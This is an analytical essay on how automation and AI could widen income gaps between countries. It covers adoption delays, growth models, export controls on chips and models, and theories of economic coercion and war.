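Suppose a machine can do an hour's worth of packing for $20, and its cost falls by 30 percent a year. A packer costs $20 an hour in the automated economy and $4 in the non-automated one. Firms in the first country buy the machine now. In the second country they wait while its cost drops to $14, $9.80, $6.86 and $4.80, and it passes $4 about four and a half years later. In general,

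*wait in years = ln(labor cost ratio) / −ln(1 − yearly fall in machine cost)*

With a ratio of 5 and a yearly fall of 30%, this is 1.61 / 0.357, or 4.5 years. Both countries automate a harder job later because its machine starts out more expensive, but the interval between them is still 4.5 years.

The ratio compares the cost of finished work, so wages alone can mislead. A Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of what a Seattle accountant earns, but also process fewer accounts a year. If the Seattle accountant processes six times as many, each account costs a fifth as much to process in Malawi, not a thirtieth.

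The speed of progress matters as much as the wage gap. If machine costs fall by only 10 percent a year, the wait grows to 15 years. If they stop falling at $10 an hour, the non-automated economy never buys the machine. This is why the poor region permanently has fewer robots in the model by Alonso and colleagues, where robots improve once, while steady progress only delays adoption.

Wages can also change during the wait. If machines abroad push down the price of the clothes a country makes, and its labor becomes ten times cheaper instead of five times, firms there wait six and a half years to automate. Cheap foreign machines can therefore delay a country's own automation. Growth from other sources would raise wages and bring automation forward.

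### What a ten-year delay does to incomes

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), a technical note for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, presents a growth model based on the same adoption rule. Its formula also gives four and a half years for the packing example. Production in the model needs many different tasks, and the limited number of people holds back growth. As machines take over more tasks, a country can grow faster by building more machines.

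In the central scenario, the frontier economies, which include China, automate everything over 15 years, and their growth rises from 2 to 18 percent a year. The other low- and middle-income countries, with 5.4 billion people, follow the same path ten years later.

The table compares two versions of the same poorer economy, one that automates along with the frontier and one that automates ten years later. The figures for years 10 to 20 come from solving his equations.

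| Years since the frontier began | Tasks automated, no delay | Tasks automated, ten-year delay | Income without the delay, as a multiple of income with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 0% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 100% | 24% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 100% | 76% | 4.4 |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 4.95 |

The percentages refer to tasks that people were still doing at the start. By year 25 the automation gap has closed, but the income gap is at its widest. The economy that didn't wait had 16 extra percentage points of annual growth for ten more years, which multiplied its relative income by 4.95 (*e*^1.6). Afterward both grow at the same rate, so the income gap never closes in the model.

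The late adopter still gets much richer. Its income per person rises from $4,200 to about $22,000 over 25 years, compared with $7,800 without AI and $108,000 if it had adopted AI without delay.

These results depend heavily on the growth rate under full automation, which Latham-Proença took from a numerical scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. He calls it a benchmark, not a forecast. If machines take over only half of the remaining tasks, frontier growth reaches 7.7 percent and a ten-year delay leads to about a 1.8-fold difference instead of a 4.95-fold one. With full automation and a five-year delay, the difference is 2.2-fold.

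The evidence for the ten years is somewhat better. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri estimated when 25 technologies arrived in 139 countries. The slowest tenth of countries got the internet and personal computers at least six years after the fastest tenth, and cellphones at least eight years after. But once technologies arrived, non-Western countries used them only 47 percent as intensively as Western ones on average. This difference has grown over two centuries, while the delays in arrival have shrunk. Latham-Proença adds a few years to account for the less intensive use.

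That adjustment is generous to the poorer countries because it only adds years to the delay. A country that never uses machines as intensively as the frontier also has a lower ceiling. The historical delays could, however, be too long for AI, since companies may hurry to adopt something that promises 18 percent growth. That will help only if they can get the power, engineers and foreign currency they need.

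The model also leaves out trade, capital flows and migration, so a country can't benefit from cheap imports while it waits, as it does in the OECD simulation, or lose its garment exports to sewing robots. It gives little information about what happens after year 25. Latham-Proença describes four possibilities: the income gap stays where it is, the AI boost fades and the followers catch up, frontier growth keeps accelerating and the gap widens without end, or the followers start growing faster than the frontier. He thinks the followers could outgrow the frontier only if growth came from ideas that anyone can copy, because machines have owners and cost money.

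### Could one country outgrow all the others?

The same delay leaves a larger income gap when growth is faster. An economy ten years behind one that grows at 2 percent a year has 18 percent less income, but if the leader grows at 18 percent, it has 83 percent less. If growth also keeps accelerating, the gap could become enormous.

Tom Davidson explores this case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to mean AI and robots that can do both office work and physical work. A country with AGI can turn output into more workers by building machines, which raise output again, so its growth rate may rise with its size. The simplest formula for this is hyperbolic growth:

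*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t)*

Here *Y₀* is output at the start, *t* is time in years and *k* measures how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose *k* is 0.001 and two countries that don't trade have outputs of 30 and 20. At first they grow at 3 and 2 percent a year. After 30 years their outputs are 300 and 50, and after 33 years they are 3,000 and 59. The formula predicts infinite output for the larger country a few months later, so it must fail at some point. The argument still holds if output comes to double every couple of years before growth hits a limit.

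Trade weakens the argument. If the two countries trade, each can use what the other makes, so growth depends on the size of their combined economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded with one another, they would form an economy three times as large and outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to stop trading and still pull ahead of everyone else. That position would also let it demand favorable terms for continuing to trade.

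Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past that threshold, and he uses Britain as a precedent. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 percent. The American share is 25 percent and can't rise eightfold, so he multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight. That raises the ratio from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 70 percent of world output.

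Britain's rise is only a loose precedent. It took four centuries and left 92 percent of world output elsewhere, so Britain could keep growing by selling to the rest of the world, whose combined economy was much larger than its own. The United States would have to reach 70 percent of world output while its customers' share fell from three-quarters to less than a third. The United States and its allies as a bloc would have less far to go, since they already produce slightly more than half of world output.

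No country makes everything it needs, though. Chips are the clearest example because making them takes specialized steps in many countries. Davidson imagines a case in which a sudden end to trade cuts output to a third on both sides, which would preserve the leader's advantage. He thinks a leader might accept that loss if growth were fast enough to soon make up for it, or might separate from the others gradually.

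The outcome depends on whether both sides lose the same share of their output. If the leader produces 60 and everyone else 40, cutting both to a third leaves 20 and about 13. But if the others hold the key steps in chipmaking and their output only halves while the leader's still falls to a third, both sides produce 20 and the lead is gone.

### Most of the factories are somewhere else

Davidson's most serious objection to his own argument is diffusion, in which other countries copy technology that the leading country had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing techniques. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to imitate just by publishing a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Customers who buy access to a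 model can also train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

A government that wanted to stop this would have to block profitable sales by its own companies, and those companies would lobby against it. American firms would also lose customers to Chinese ones. Davidson adds that excluding friendly democracies from trade would conflict with values many Americans hold.

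He also points out that most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. AI that can only think needs people and machines to carry out its plans, so an American AI company would earn the most by working with foreign manufacturers. Its system might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots on their existing equipment, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. If this happened across the world, most of the new machines would be outside the leading country, even if it had invented all of them.

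This matters more for output than for income. An American AI supplier without rivals could charge the German factory most of what the factory gained, and if American companies bought the factory, its profits would count toward American national income. A country's national income could therefore grow faster than the world's even if its GDP did not.

A poorer country would gain less from this kind of diffusion than Germany, because it has fewer factories to improve. It might still attract new factories while its workers remain useful to the AI. Once robots can build and run factories alone, its workers would no longer be a reason to build there, though cheap land, sunlight or minerals might be.

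Davidson concludes that a country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a group that seized power in a coup, or an American-led bloc that wanted to leave authoritarian countries behind, might try this. He is unsure whether the spread of technology would still keep that bloc from reaching 90 percent of world output.

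Whether the gap closes depends partly on whether copying speeds up along with invention. If copying a product takes three years and the leader grows at 3 percent a year, the copier is about 9 percent behind. If the leader's output doubles every year, the same delay puts the copier at an eighth of the leader's level. Countries that can use equally good AI to study foreign products should copy much faster than they do today, while those that rely on human engineers probably won't.

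### When a lead feeds itself

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when a temporary lead in AGI becomes permanent. He calls a lead a decisive economic advantage if it widens by itself until the follower can no longer catch up through ordinary policy or competition.

The model tracks four gaps between a leading bloc and a following one, which together determine the gap in income. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is, the deployment gap is the difference in how much work that AI does, and the hardware gap is the difference in the computing capacity to run it. The fourth gap, in ordinary capital, matters when investment adjusts slowly.

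In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts at once. After the leader's initial head start ends, the technology gap *x* and the deployment gap *z* change each year by

*change in x = a · x + β · z*

*change in z = ρ · x + d · z*

The technology gap tends to close if *a* is negative, because the follower copies, and the deployment gap closes if *d* is negative, as AI use spreads. *β* measures how much the leader's AI improves as its use widens, and *ρ* measures how much its use grows as it improves. The gaps close only if *a* + *d* is negative and *a* · *d* is greater than *β* · *ρ*.

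Suppose each gap would shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year on its own, so *a* · *d* is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If the technology and deployment gaps start out equal, 37 percent of the lead remains after ten years. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the same lead grows to 2.7 times its original size over the same period. The follower copies equally fast in both cases, but in the second the leader learns faster than the follower copies.

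A lead can widen in two other ways. If better AI speeds up AI research enough, *a* becomes positive and the technology gap compounds, a process called an intelligence explosion. If a hardware shortage limits deployment, the leader can spend its higher income on more hardware, which lets it use more AI, learn more and earn more.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The counts below are totals across all eight combinations of investment speed and head start.

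| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gap closes over time | 844 | 21% |
| Gap widens, but the leader is less than 100 times richer after 20 years | 1,132 | 28% |
| Leader becomes at least 100 times richer within 20 years | 2,024 | 51% |

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for *a*. He drew it evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, and five-eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the runs start from the assumption that the technology gap feeds itself. This group includes 1,942 of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap. Among the 1,500 or so other runs, the gap closes in slightly more than half and reaches a hundredfold in only 82, of which 80 come from reinvestment in hardware. The model is therefore fairly reassuring for anyone who doubts that an intelligence explosion will last.

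The length of the head start affects how far the gap widens more than whether it widens. With fast investment, raising the head start from 3 to 24 months increases the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent, while the share in which the gap closes stays near 20 percent.

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader is five times richer. One package of measures tightly limits the leader's access to advanced chips and also limits its ability to expand hardware. At medium strength, it prevents a hundredfold gap in 6 percent of the cases with an intelligence explosion and 68 percent of the others. At high strength, it does so in about 12 percent and 93 percent. Strong measures taken earlier prevent the gap in about a quarter of the intelligence-explosion cases. In general, moderate action early does more than tougher action after the gap has widened.

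These measures suit a rival power, since a country that makes no chips and buys few can't deny them to anyone. Neither of the two packages Sytsma tested includes faster adoption by the follower, which is the main choice open to a non-automated economy.

Sytsma describes the model as stylized, and its simplifications matter a great deal here. It has a single good and no goods trade between the two blocs, so the follower can't buy cheap software from the leader, lose export markets to it or find an industry where it has a comparative advantage. Better software abroad made the garment workers in the earlier example better off, but in this model it would only widen the income gap.

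Sytsma also assumes that copying gets no easier as the gap grows and that AGI can replace people completely. He notes that if copying did get easier, gaps that widen without limit in his equations would stop growing at some very large size. He argues in an appendix that a lead can become permanent even if AGI can't replace people completely.

### How far behind countries are now

AI models themselves spread quickly. A capability becomes available without the original developer's permission once an open-weight model matches it. *Open-weight models*, a collection of results from the research group Epoch AI, reports a lag of about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI later put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on a broad index of capabilities.

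The lag is longer on some tasks. In September 2026, open models were about seven months behind in interpreting photos of furniture assembly, and in October they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, finds a similar lag of four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Public benchmarks may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions.

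Even a ten-month delay is much shorter than the delays in the growth model. At 16 extra percentage points of growth a year, it would leave a country's income about 12 percent lower than it would have been without the delay. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so a country that relies on open models also depends on those companies continuing to publish them.

People in poorer countries start using AI later than its release dates suggest. In Microsoft's figures, the share of people in the Global South who use AI rose by about 3 points in the year to mid-2026. At that pace, it would take about two more years, until about mid-2028, to reach the 22.9 percent that the Global North had in the first half of 2025, so the South is roughly three years behind. This estimate is rough because adoption rarely grows at a steady pace, and it covers individuals, not companies.

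Physical automation probably takes longer, because anything that raises the cost of using a machine lengthens the wait. Suppose a $100,000 packing machine lasts ten years. A firm that borrows at 5 percent pays about $13,000 a year, and one that borrows at 15 percent pays about $20,000. If machine costs fall by 30 percent a year, the higher interest rate adds 1.2 years to the wait. Power cuts that stop the machine a third of the time raise the cost of each package by half, which adds another 1.1 years. With labor that costs a fifth as much, the total wait is almost seven years. A shortage of engineers who can install and repair the machine would lengthen it further.

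The supply of chips and electricity also limits how fast a country can catch up after it decides to. Sytsma cites construction times of 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centers and 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories. A country without data centers can rent computing power abroad, but it competes with buyers whose workers cost more. A company that saves $20 for each hour of work it automates can outbid one that saves $4. If chips remain scarce, their makers will serve high-wage markets first, and prices in poorer countries may fall much more slowly than 30 percent a year.

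### What would show which view is right

If one country is starting to outgrow the others, its growth rate should rise as its economy gets bigger, and its share of world output should climb toward half. The United States showed no sign of this from 2016 to 2024, when its output per head grew by about 1.9 percent a year, compared with 5.3 percent in China. But output per head in sub-Saharan Africa fell by 0.3 percent a year over the same period. Much of the world was therefore failing to catch up before AI could have had much effect.

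If the growth model is right, growth in poorer countries should rise by about as much as at the frontier, but some years later. A smaller or shorter rise would suggest that they have a lower ceiling. Evidence on how much work companies automate would help, if statisticians in rich and poor countries asked the same questions. If use by companies in poorer countries is about three years behind, like use by individuals, a ten-year delay is too pessimistic. If companies start on time but automate little, as with older technologies, ten years may be too optimistic.

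The lag of open models is the easiest figure to track, but it has to be compared with the speed of progress. If the lag stays at six months while the frontier moves twice as fast, the capability gap doubles. A shrinking lag would support Davidson's diffusion objection, while a growing lag would support the cases in the RAND model where the gap widens, as would the main publishers ceasing to release their models.

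In that model, it also matters whether companies' AI improves as they gain customers. If developers with few users keep publishing AI models only months behind the best, learning from use is probably weak, and the feedback loop between deployment and technology may not be strong enough to outweigh copying. Rapid growth in the leaders' hardware spending as their income rises would be a warning sign that the gap could widen, particularly if followers can't buy the chips to match it.

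Finally, the location of new factories would test Davidson's point about where the world's machines are. If robot makers build their plants in Germany, Mexico or Thailand, the technology is spreading, but if they build most of them in the country that designed the robots, its lead in AI is becoming a lead in machines, which other countries can't download as they can software.

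## Dependence, coercion and the risk of war

If most of the new machines end up in a few countries, their governments gain ways to pressure the others. A government that expects to fall further behind every year may also prefer to act while it still can. Political scientists have studied both situations for decades, but the states in their cases differed in territory, oil or weapons rather than in how automated they were.

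### Trade as a reason not to fight

Countries that trade with each other would lose that trade in a war, so liberal theorists of international relations expect trade to help keep the peace. Realists reply that depending on a foreign country is a weakness that a state may try to escape by seizing the resources and markets it needs. The review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* finds considerable evidence for both views.

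Dale Copeland tried to reconcile them in his book *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). According to H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians, he argues that governments act on the trade and investment they expect in the future, not on current levels.

Suppose trade brings a country gains worth 10 a year for the next ten years. A war would end the trade, cost another 20 and give the country an even chance of a prize worth 100. If the country expects trade to continue, war costs it 120 for an expected gain of 50. If it expects the same 10 this year but expects the gains to halve every year after that, they add up to only about 20, so war costs 40 and looks worthwhile.

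Japan in 1941 is the classic example of coercion leading a dependent country to war. It bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington froze its assets that summer and the shipments stopped. The Japanese navy had enough oil for two years at most, and Japan attacked the United States in December.

Automation can create the same kind of bad expectations. In the garment example, the automated economy gains from trade only while its machines need more than 0.2 hours per garment. At 0.1 hours it sews some of its own garments and would lose nothing by closing the border. Workers in the non-automated economy would lose a lot, because an hour of their labor would buy 0.1 units of software instead of 0.25. Until the machines need only 0.04 hours, the automated economy can threaten to stop trading without losing anything itself, so trade restrains only the poorer country.

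Even trade that benefits both sides has an uncertain effect on the risk of war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that a country with a lot to lose is less likely to start a war, but its enemy may demand more because of that. They also object that Copeland's theory doesn't trace expectations back to anything an observer could measure. Automation partly meets this objection, since observers can measure the falling cost of machine sewing for years before the orders stop.

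Bad expectations about trade lead to war only if force can win back what trade no longer provides. In 1942, Japan could capture oil fields in the Dutch East Indies. Thailand can't regain lost customers for its shirts by force, and an army that captured a foreign data center would still need spare parts, engineers and new models from elsewhere. Force would be more useful to an automated economy that wanted copper or lithium, because the deposits can't move and robots could mine them with few local workers. But such an economy could usually buy the minerals for much less than a war would cost, or get good terms by threatening force, as Britain did with its gunboats.

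### Who controls the hubs

States can also threaten each other by economic means. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that the networks that carry money, information and goods tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points in the network. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what other countries do, which they call the panopticon effect, or to cut those countries off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

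To use a network hub against other countries, a state needs both a big economy and laws that let it give orders to the companies that run the hub. In the messaging system that banks use for international payments, the United States and its allies could collect information and cut other states off, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic authority to order companies to cut other states off.

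Rented AI allows both uses. The Thai insurer in the first example sends every claim to a data center near Seoul. If Korean law allowed it, officials could find out which Thais were ill or order the service stopped. A supplier without rivals can raise its price, but a government order to stop the service would leave the insurer unable to process claims. If the insurer had laid off its claims staff, it would take a long time to recover.

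Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, leading liberal theorists, expected networks to have several hubs and lopsided dependence to shrink as others filled the gaps. So far this fits AI models better than chips. Companies in several countries publish open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by months, but most advanced AI chips are American designs made in Taiwan.

### Chips and models as bargaining tools

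The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, but with many reversals. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for certain chips and began reviewing applications case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the change, and the conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each chip to China to half the number sold for use in the United States.

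China then limited the purchases itself. It approved imports of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, and most of the chips Washington had licensed for ByteDance and Tencent had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Chinese chipmakers had meanwhile taken much of the market. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason (Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). A chokepoint loses some of its force each time a government uses it, because the target country starts building a substitute.

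A rule that took effect on November 19 extends American controls on chip sales to chip rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a data center anywhere in the world needs licensed chips if it provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is roughly 760 H200 chips. The rule also removed an export classification for AI model weights (the files that contain a trained model) that the government had announced in January 2025 but never enforced. American officials therefore have much stronger legal control over chips than over models.

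The rule also covers countries that are not rivals. Exporters now need licenses to send advanced chips to Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will pass them on, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Qualifying American-owned companies in those countries are exempt, so they can open data centers there without a license. A Thai firm that wants to run an open-weight model on its own machines, to avoid depending on foreign AI suppliers, still depends on American export licenses for the chips.

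In October 2026 China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, and exporters already have to register some transfers. People abroad can still use Chinese AI through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and technology that is already public is exempt (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). The draft would ban exports of core technology for models trained on China's most sensitive data and for agents that serve defense or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

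Other large models would need a license if they took at least 10^26 calculations to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or rank among the world's ten best. 南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) lists three Chinese models above the size threshold. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, is closed, so it doesn't qualify for the exemption for public technology.

The exemption means that countries that rely on open Chinese models keep access to those already published, but access to future models is less certain. Since June, officials have discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones, with options that range from simple registration to keeping the best models at home. They had made no decision when Gradient Flow published *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). American companies already limit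 access too. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are majority-owned by Chinese groups.

Governments can also control who owns a technology. The company behind Manus, an AI agent that Chinese engineers developed, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. China's planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal in April 2026, and the company became independent again in August.

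### Dependence in the other direction

China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, the metals that go into the strong magnets in robots, cars and missiles. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago plant for several days. China announced much wider controls that October.

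Both governments then backed down. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies (Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025)). In the autumn of 2026, after a visit by President Xi, they agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and to start talks on AI. The trade expert Wendy Cutler, quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026), warned that China's new draft export controls could bring American retaliation.

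The loss per month without a product, multiplied by the months it takes to find a replacement, is a better measure of how much pressure its seller can apply than the product's value. Suppose a country loses 50 a month without foreign AI services but can switch to an open model in two months. It would lose 100 if the supplier cut it off. The supplier loses only 20 a month without the country's magnets, but needs two years to build a refinery, so it stands to lose 480. A non-automated economy with a hard-to-replace mineral could therefore have more leverage than its supplier, at least until the refinery opens. A country that sells shirts or call-center work has no such leverage, because the automated economy can replace those with its own machines.

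Copeland's argument suggests a danger in using these tools at all, because every restriction leads the other side to expect less trade. At this year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Chinese participants complained more about export controls and blacklists than about tariffs, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Both countries are also spending heavily to replace what the other supplies. Each new factory reduces the harm the next embargo would do, which weakens one reason to avoid a break.

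### Fighting before the balance shifts

War destroys things, so there is always some division of the spoils that both sides would prefer to fighting. Political scientists therefore ask why states don't agree on one. One answer, from James Fearon and Robert Powell, is the commitment problem. A state that is getting stronger can promise to be generous later, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) sets out the mathematics.

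Suppose two states dispute an income of 1 a year for eleven years. Either can start a war, which costs each side 0.1 and gives the winner the whole income from then on. Today each has an even chance of winning. After the first year, one state's chance will drop to 0.2 and stay there.

If the declining state fights now, it expects 0.5 × 11 − 0.1, or 5.4. If it waits, it can get at most the whole income of the first year, which is 1. After that, the risen state has to offer only what the declining state could expect from a war at its new odds, 0.2 × 10 − 0.1, or 1.9. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2.9.

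| What the declining state can expect over eleven years | Value |
|---|---|
| War now | 5.4 |
| Waiting, if the risen state offers as little as it can | 2.9 |
| Waiting, if the risen state offers as much as it can credibly promise | 3.1 |
| An equal split every year, if both sides kept to it | 5.5 |

The third row shows Powell's upper limit. The risen state would expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.1, or 7.9, from starting a war, so no promise it makes to accept less is believable. This leaves at most 2.1 for its rival over the last ten years. Both states would prefer the equal split to war, but the split would require the risen state to accept 5 when it could get 7.9 by fighting.

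Under Powell's general condition, war follows when the shift in power in one period exceeds the amount saved by avoiding war. Here, what the rising state can expect from a war increases by 2.5 in a year, from 5.4 to 7.9, while avoiding the war saves only 0.2.

An automation gap could produce such a shift if robots and AI determine who wins wars and one side gets them first. The follower would then have a reason to act early. Sytsma recommends that governments prepare options they can use quickly, because economic countermeasures work best while the gap is small. But these preparations are also risky, because the leader can't easily tell whether the follower is preparing for an embargo or an attack.

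### Why the shift may not lead to war

The arithmetic applies to states close in strength. If a country's chance of winning will fall from 0.02 to 0.01, fighting now is worth 0.12, which may be less than its income in the first year alone. Most non-automated economies are this weak relative to the United States or China. Their weakness gives them little reason to fight now, but it doesn't protect them from coercion.

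A more destructive war also changes the answer. In the example, the declining state prefers to wait once war costs each side more than 1.25 years of the disputed income. In Powell's version for patient states, war destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake, and the declining state attacks only if its chance of winning is about to drop by more than

*d / (1 − d)*

If war destroys a tenth of what is at stake, a sudden drop of 11 percentage points in a country's probability of winning is enough to give it a reason to fight. If war destroys half, no drop is large enough, because a probability can't fall by more than 100 points. A nuclear war would probably destroy at least half, so two nuclear powers have little reason to fight over a shift of this kind.

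This protection lasts only as long as both sides' weapons can survive an attack. A far more automated state might learn to track submarines or intercept missiles, which would make war less harmful to itself and weaken its rival's position. China and the United States have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which reduces the risk of an accident but not the risk that one side loses its deterrent.

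The size of the shift is also uncertain. Suppose the declining state thinks its chance of winning might not drop at all. If it doesn't drop, the rival could credibly offer it 5.1 over the last ten years instead of 2.1. The declining state would therefore prefer war only if it put the probability of a drop above 23 percent, or above 83 percent if war costs 1 instead of 0.1. The wide disagreement among forecasts of AI's effects thus makes an attack much less attractive, but only if war is costly.

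Uncertainty can also cause war, because a state that doesn't know how strong its opponent is may offer too little in negotiations and provoke a fight. Governments have good reasons to exaggerate their military AI, which makes their strength harder to judge.

The speed of the shift matters most. If the same drop from 0.5 to 0.2 takes ten years, at 3 points a year, the rising state can buy peace. It has to give its rival 0.8 of the first year's income, 0.74 of the second, and less each year after that, down to 0.1 in the last. The largest payments have to come early, while the rival is still strong enough to demand them. The rival gets the same 5.4 it would expect from a war, and the rising state gets 5.6 instead of 5.4.

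Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, points out that states can negotiate about the sources of power, as they do when they create demilitarized zones or give up weapons programs. In his model, shifts in power never lead to war if such bargains are possible. For AI, such bargains could limit how much computing power each side installs or what it lets military systems do.

Two of Powell's other arguments are less reassuring. One is that a state may attack because deterring its rival forever would be too expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might one day force the country to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate." The United States had a large lead in nuclear weapons over a rival that was catching up, but it chose decades of military spending instead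 of attacking.

Leaders can also gain from a war that is bad for their country. Suppose a settlement would secure 50 percent of a disputed prize, and a war would secure 45 percent on average after accounting for the destruction. The ruling party controls 80 percent of the state's resources in office and 20 percent out of it. If it has a 50 percent chance of staying in power after a settlement and a 90 percent chance after a victory, the party can expect to control 25 percent of the prize by settling and 33 percent by going to war. Mass layoffs in export industries could create this incentive by making the government likely to fall if it does nothing.

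### Promises to share the gains

A peaceful division of the gains from automation has the same weakness as the equal split in the example. The automated economy would have to keep paying after the other side could no longer force it to.

Yearly transfers are the easiest kind of support to cut off. The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal from researchers at Oxford, would have AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. A court could enforce such a contract against a company, but the company's government could change the law. Transfers between states have lasted longest where the recipient keeps something the payer wants. The United States has paid Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau for decades and in 2024 approved $7.1 billion for the next twenty years, partly because the agreements let it keep other countries' forces out of a large area of the Pacific.

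Guaranteed access to AI is only as reliable as the rule that grants it. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates into a group of countries with easier access to American technology. Four months later, it added Thailand and four other countries to the list of those that need licenses for chips. That rule took effect three days after its release, with public comments to follow. An agreement would be harder to break if it delivered the chips and model files in advance. No one can switch off a downloaded model from abroad, although chips wear out within several years and the model soon falls behind newer ones.

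Joint ownership gives weaker protection than it appears to. If Thai savers own shares in machines in Korea, their income depends on Korea continuing to respect foreign property. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. Thailand is unlikely to provoke a freeze in that way, but the case shows that a government can block foreign-owned assets within its borders in a few days. Machines inside Thailand are harder for Korea to take back, even if Korean companies own them.

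The satellite organization Intelsat is the best precedent for sharing a new technology. The United States held 61 percent of it in 1964 and let that share fall to less than half as other countries used the satellites more. But an international phone call needs a ground station at each end, so the Americans had little to gain by keeping the network to themselves. An automated economy has less reason to share its technology because it can run its factories without a partner.

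Mutual dependence can enforce a promise in the same way if each side makes parts that the other needs, as countries do in the chip industry today. This works until the stronger side learns to make the missing parts. Forethought's essay suggests that, once economies grow fast enough, a few weeks of slower growth might seem worth accepting to gain dominance.

The same essay gives a reason why a group of leading countries might choose not to leave the others behind. If 51 of 100 equal members can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this might prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind. Davidson doubts that this would stop a group with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government can keep its regions together.

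That leaves agreements to limit the shift itself, which depend less on future generosity. They fail if one side has to give up its advantage before it can check what the other is doing. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and to destroy its bombs once controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks collapsed.

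The institutions for a similar bargain over AI are new. In September 2026 China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, opened in July to promote AI development and coordinate its governance (Li (2026), in *Notes from the Asia Pacific region*). Inspectors could check a limit on large data centers fairly easily, because such sites use as much electricity as a city. A limit on software that gets more out of the same chips would be harder to check.
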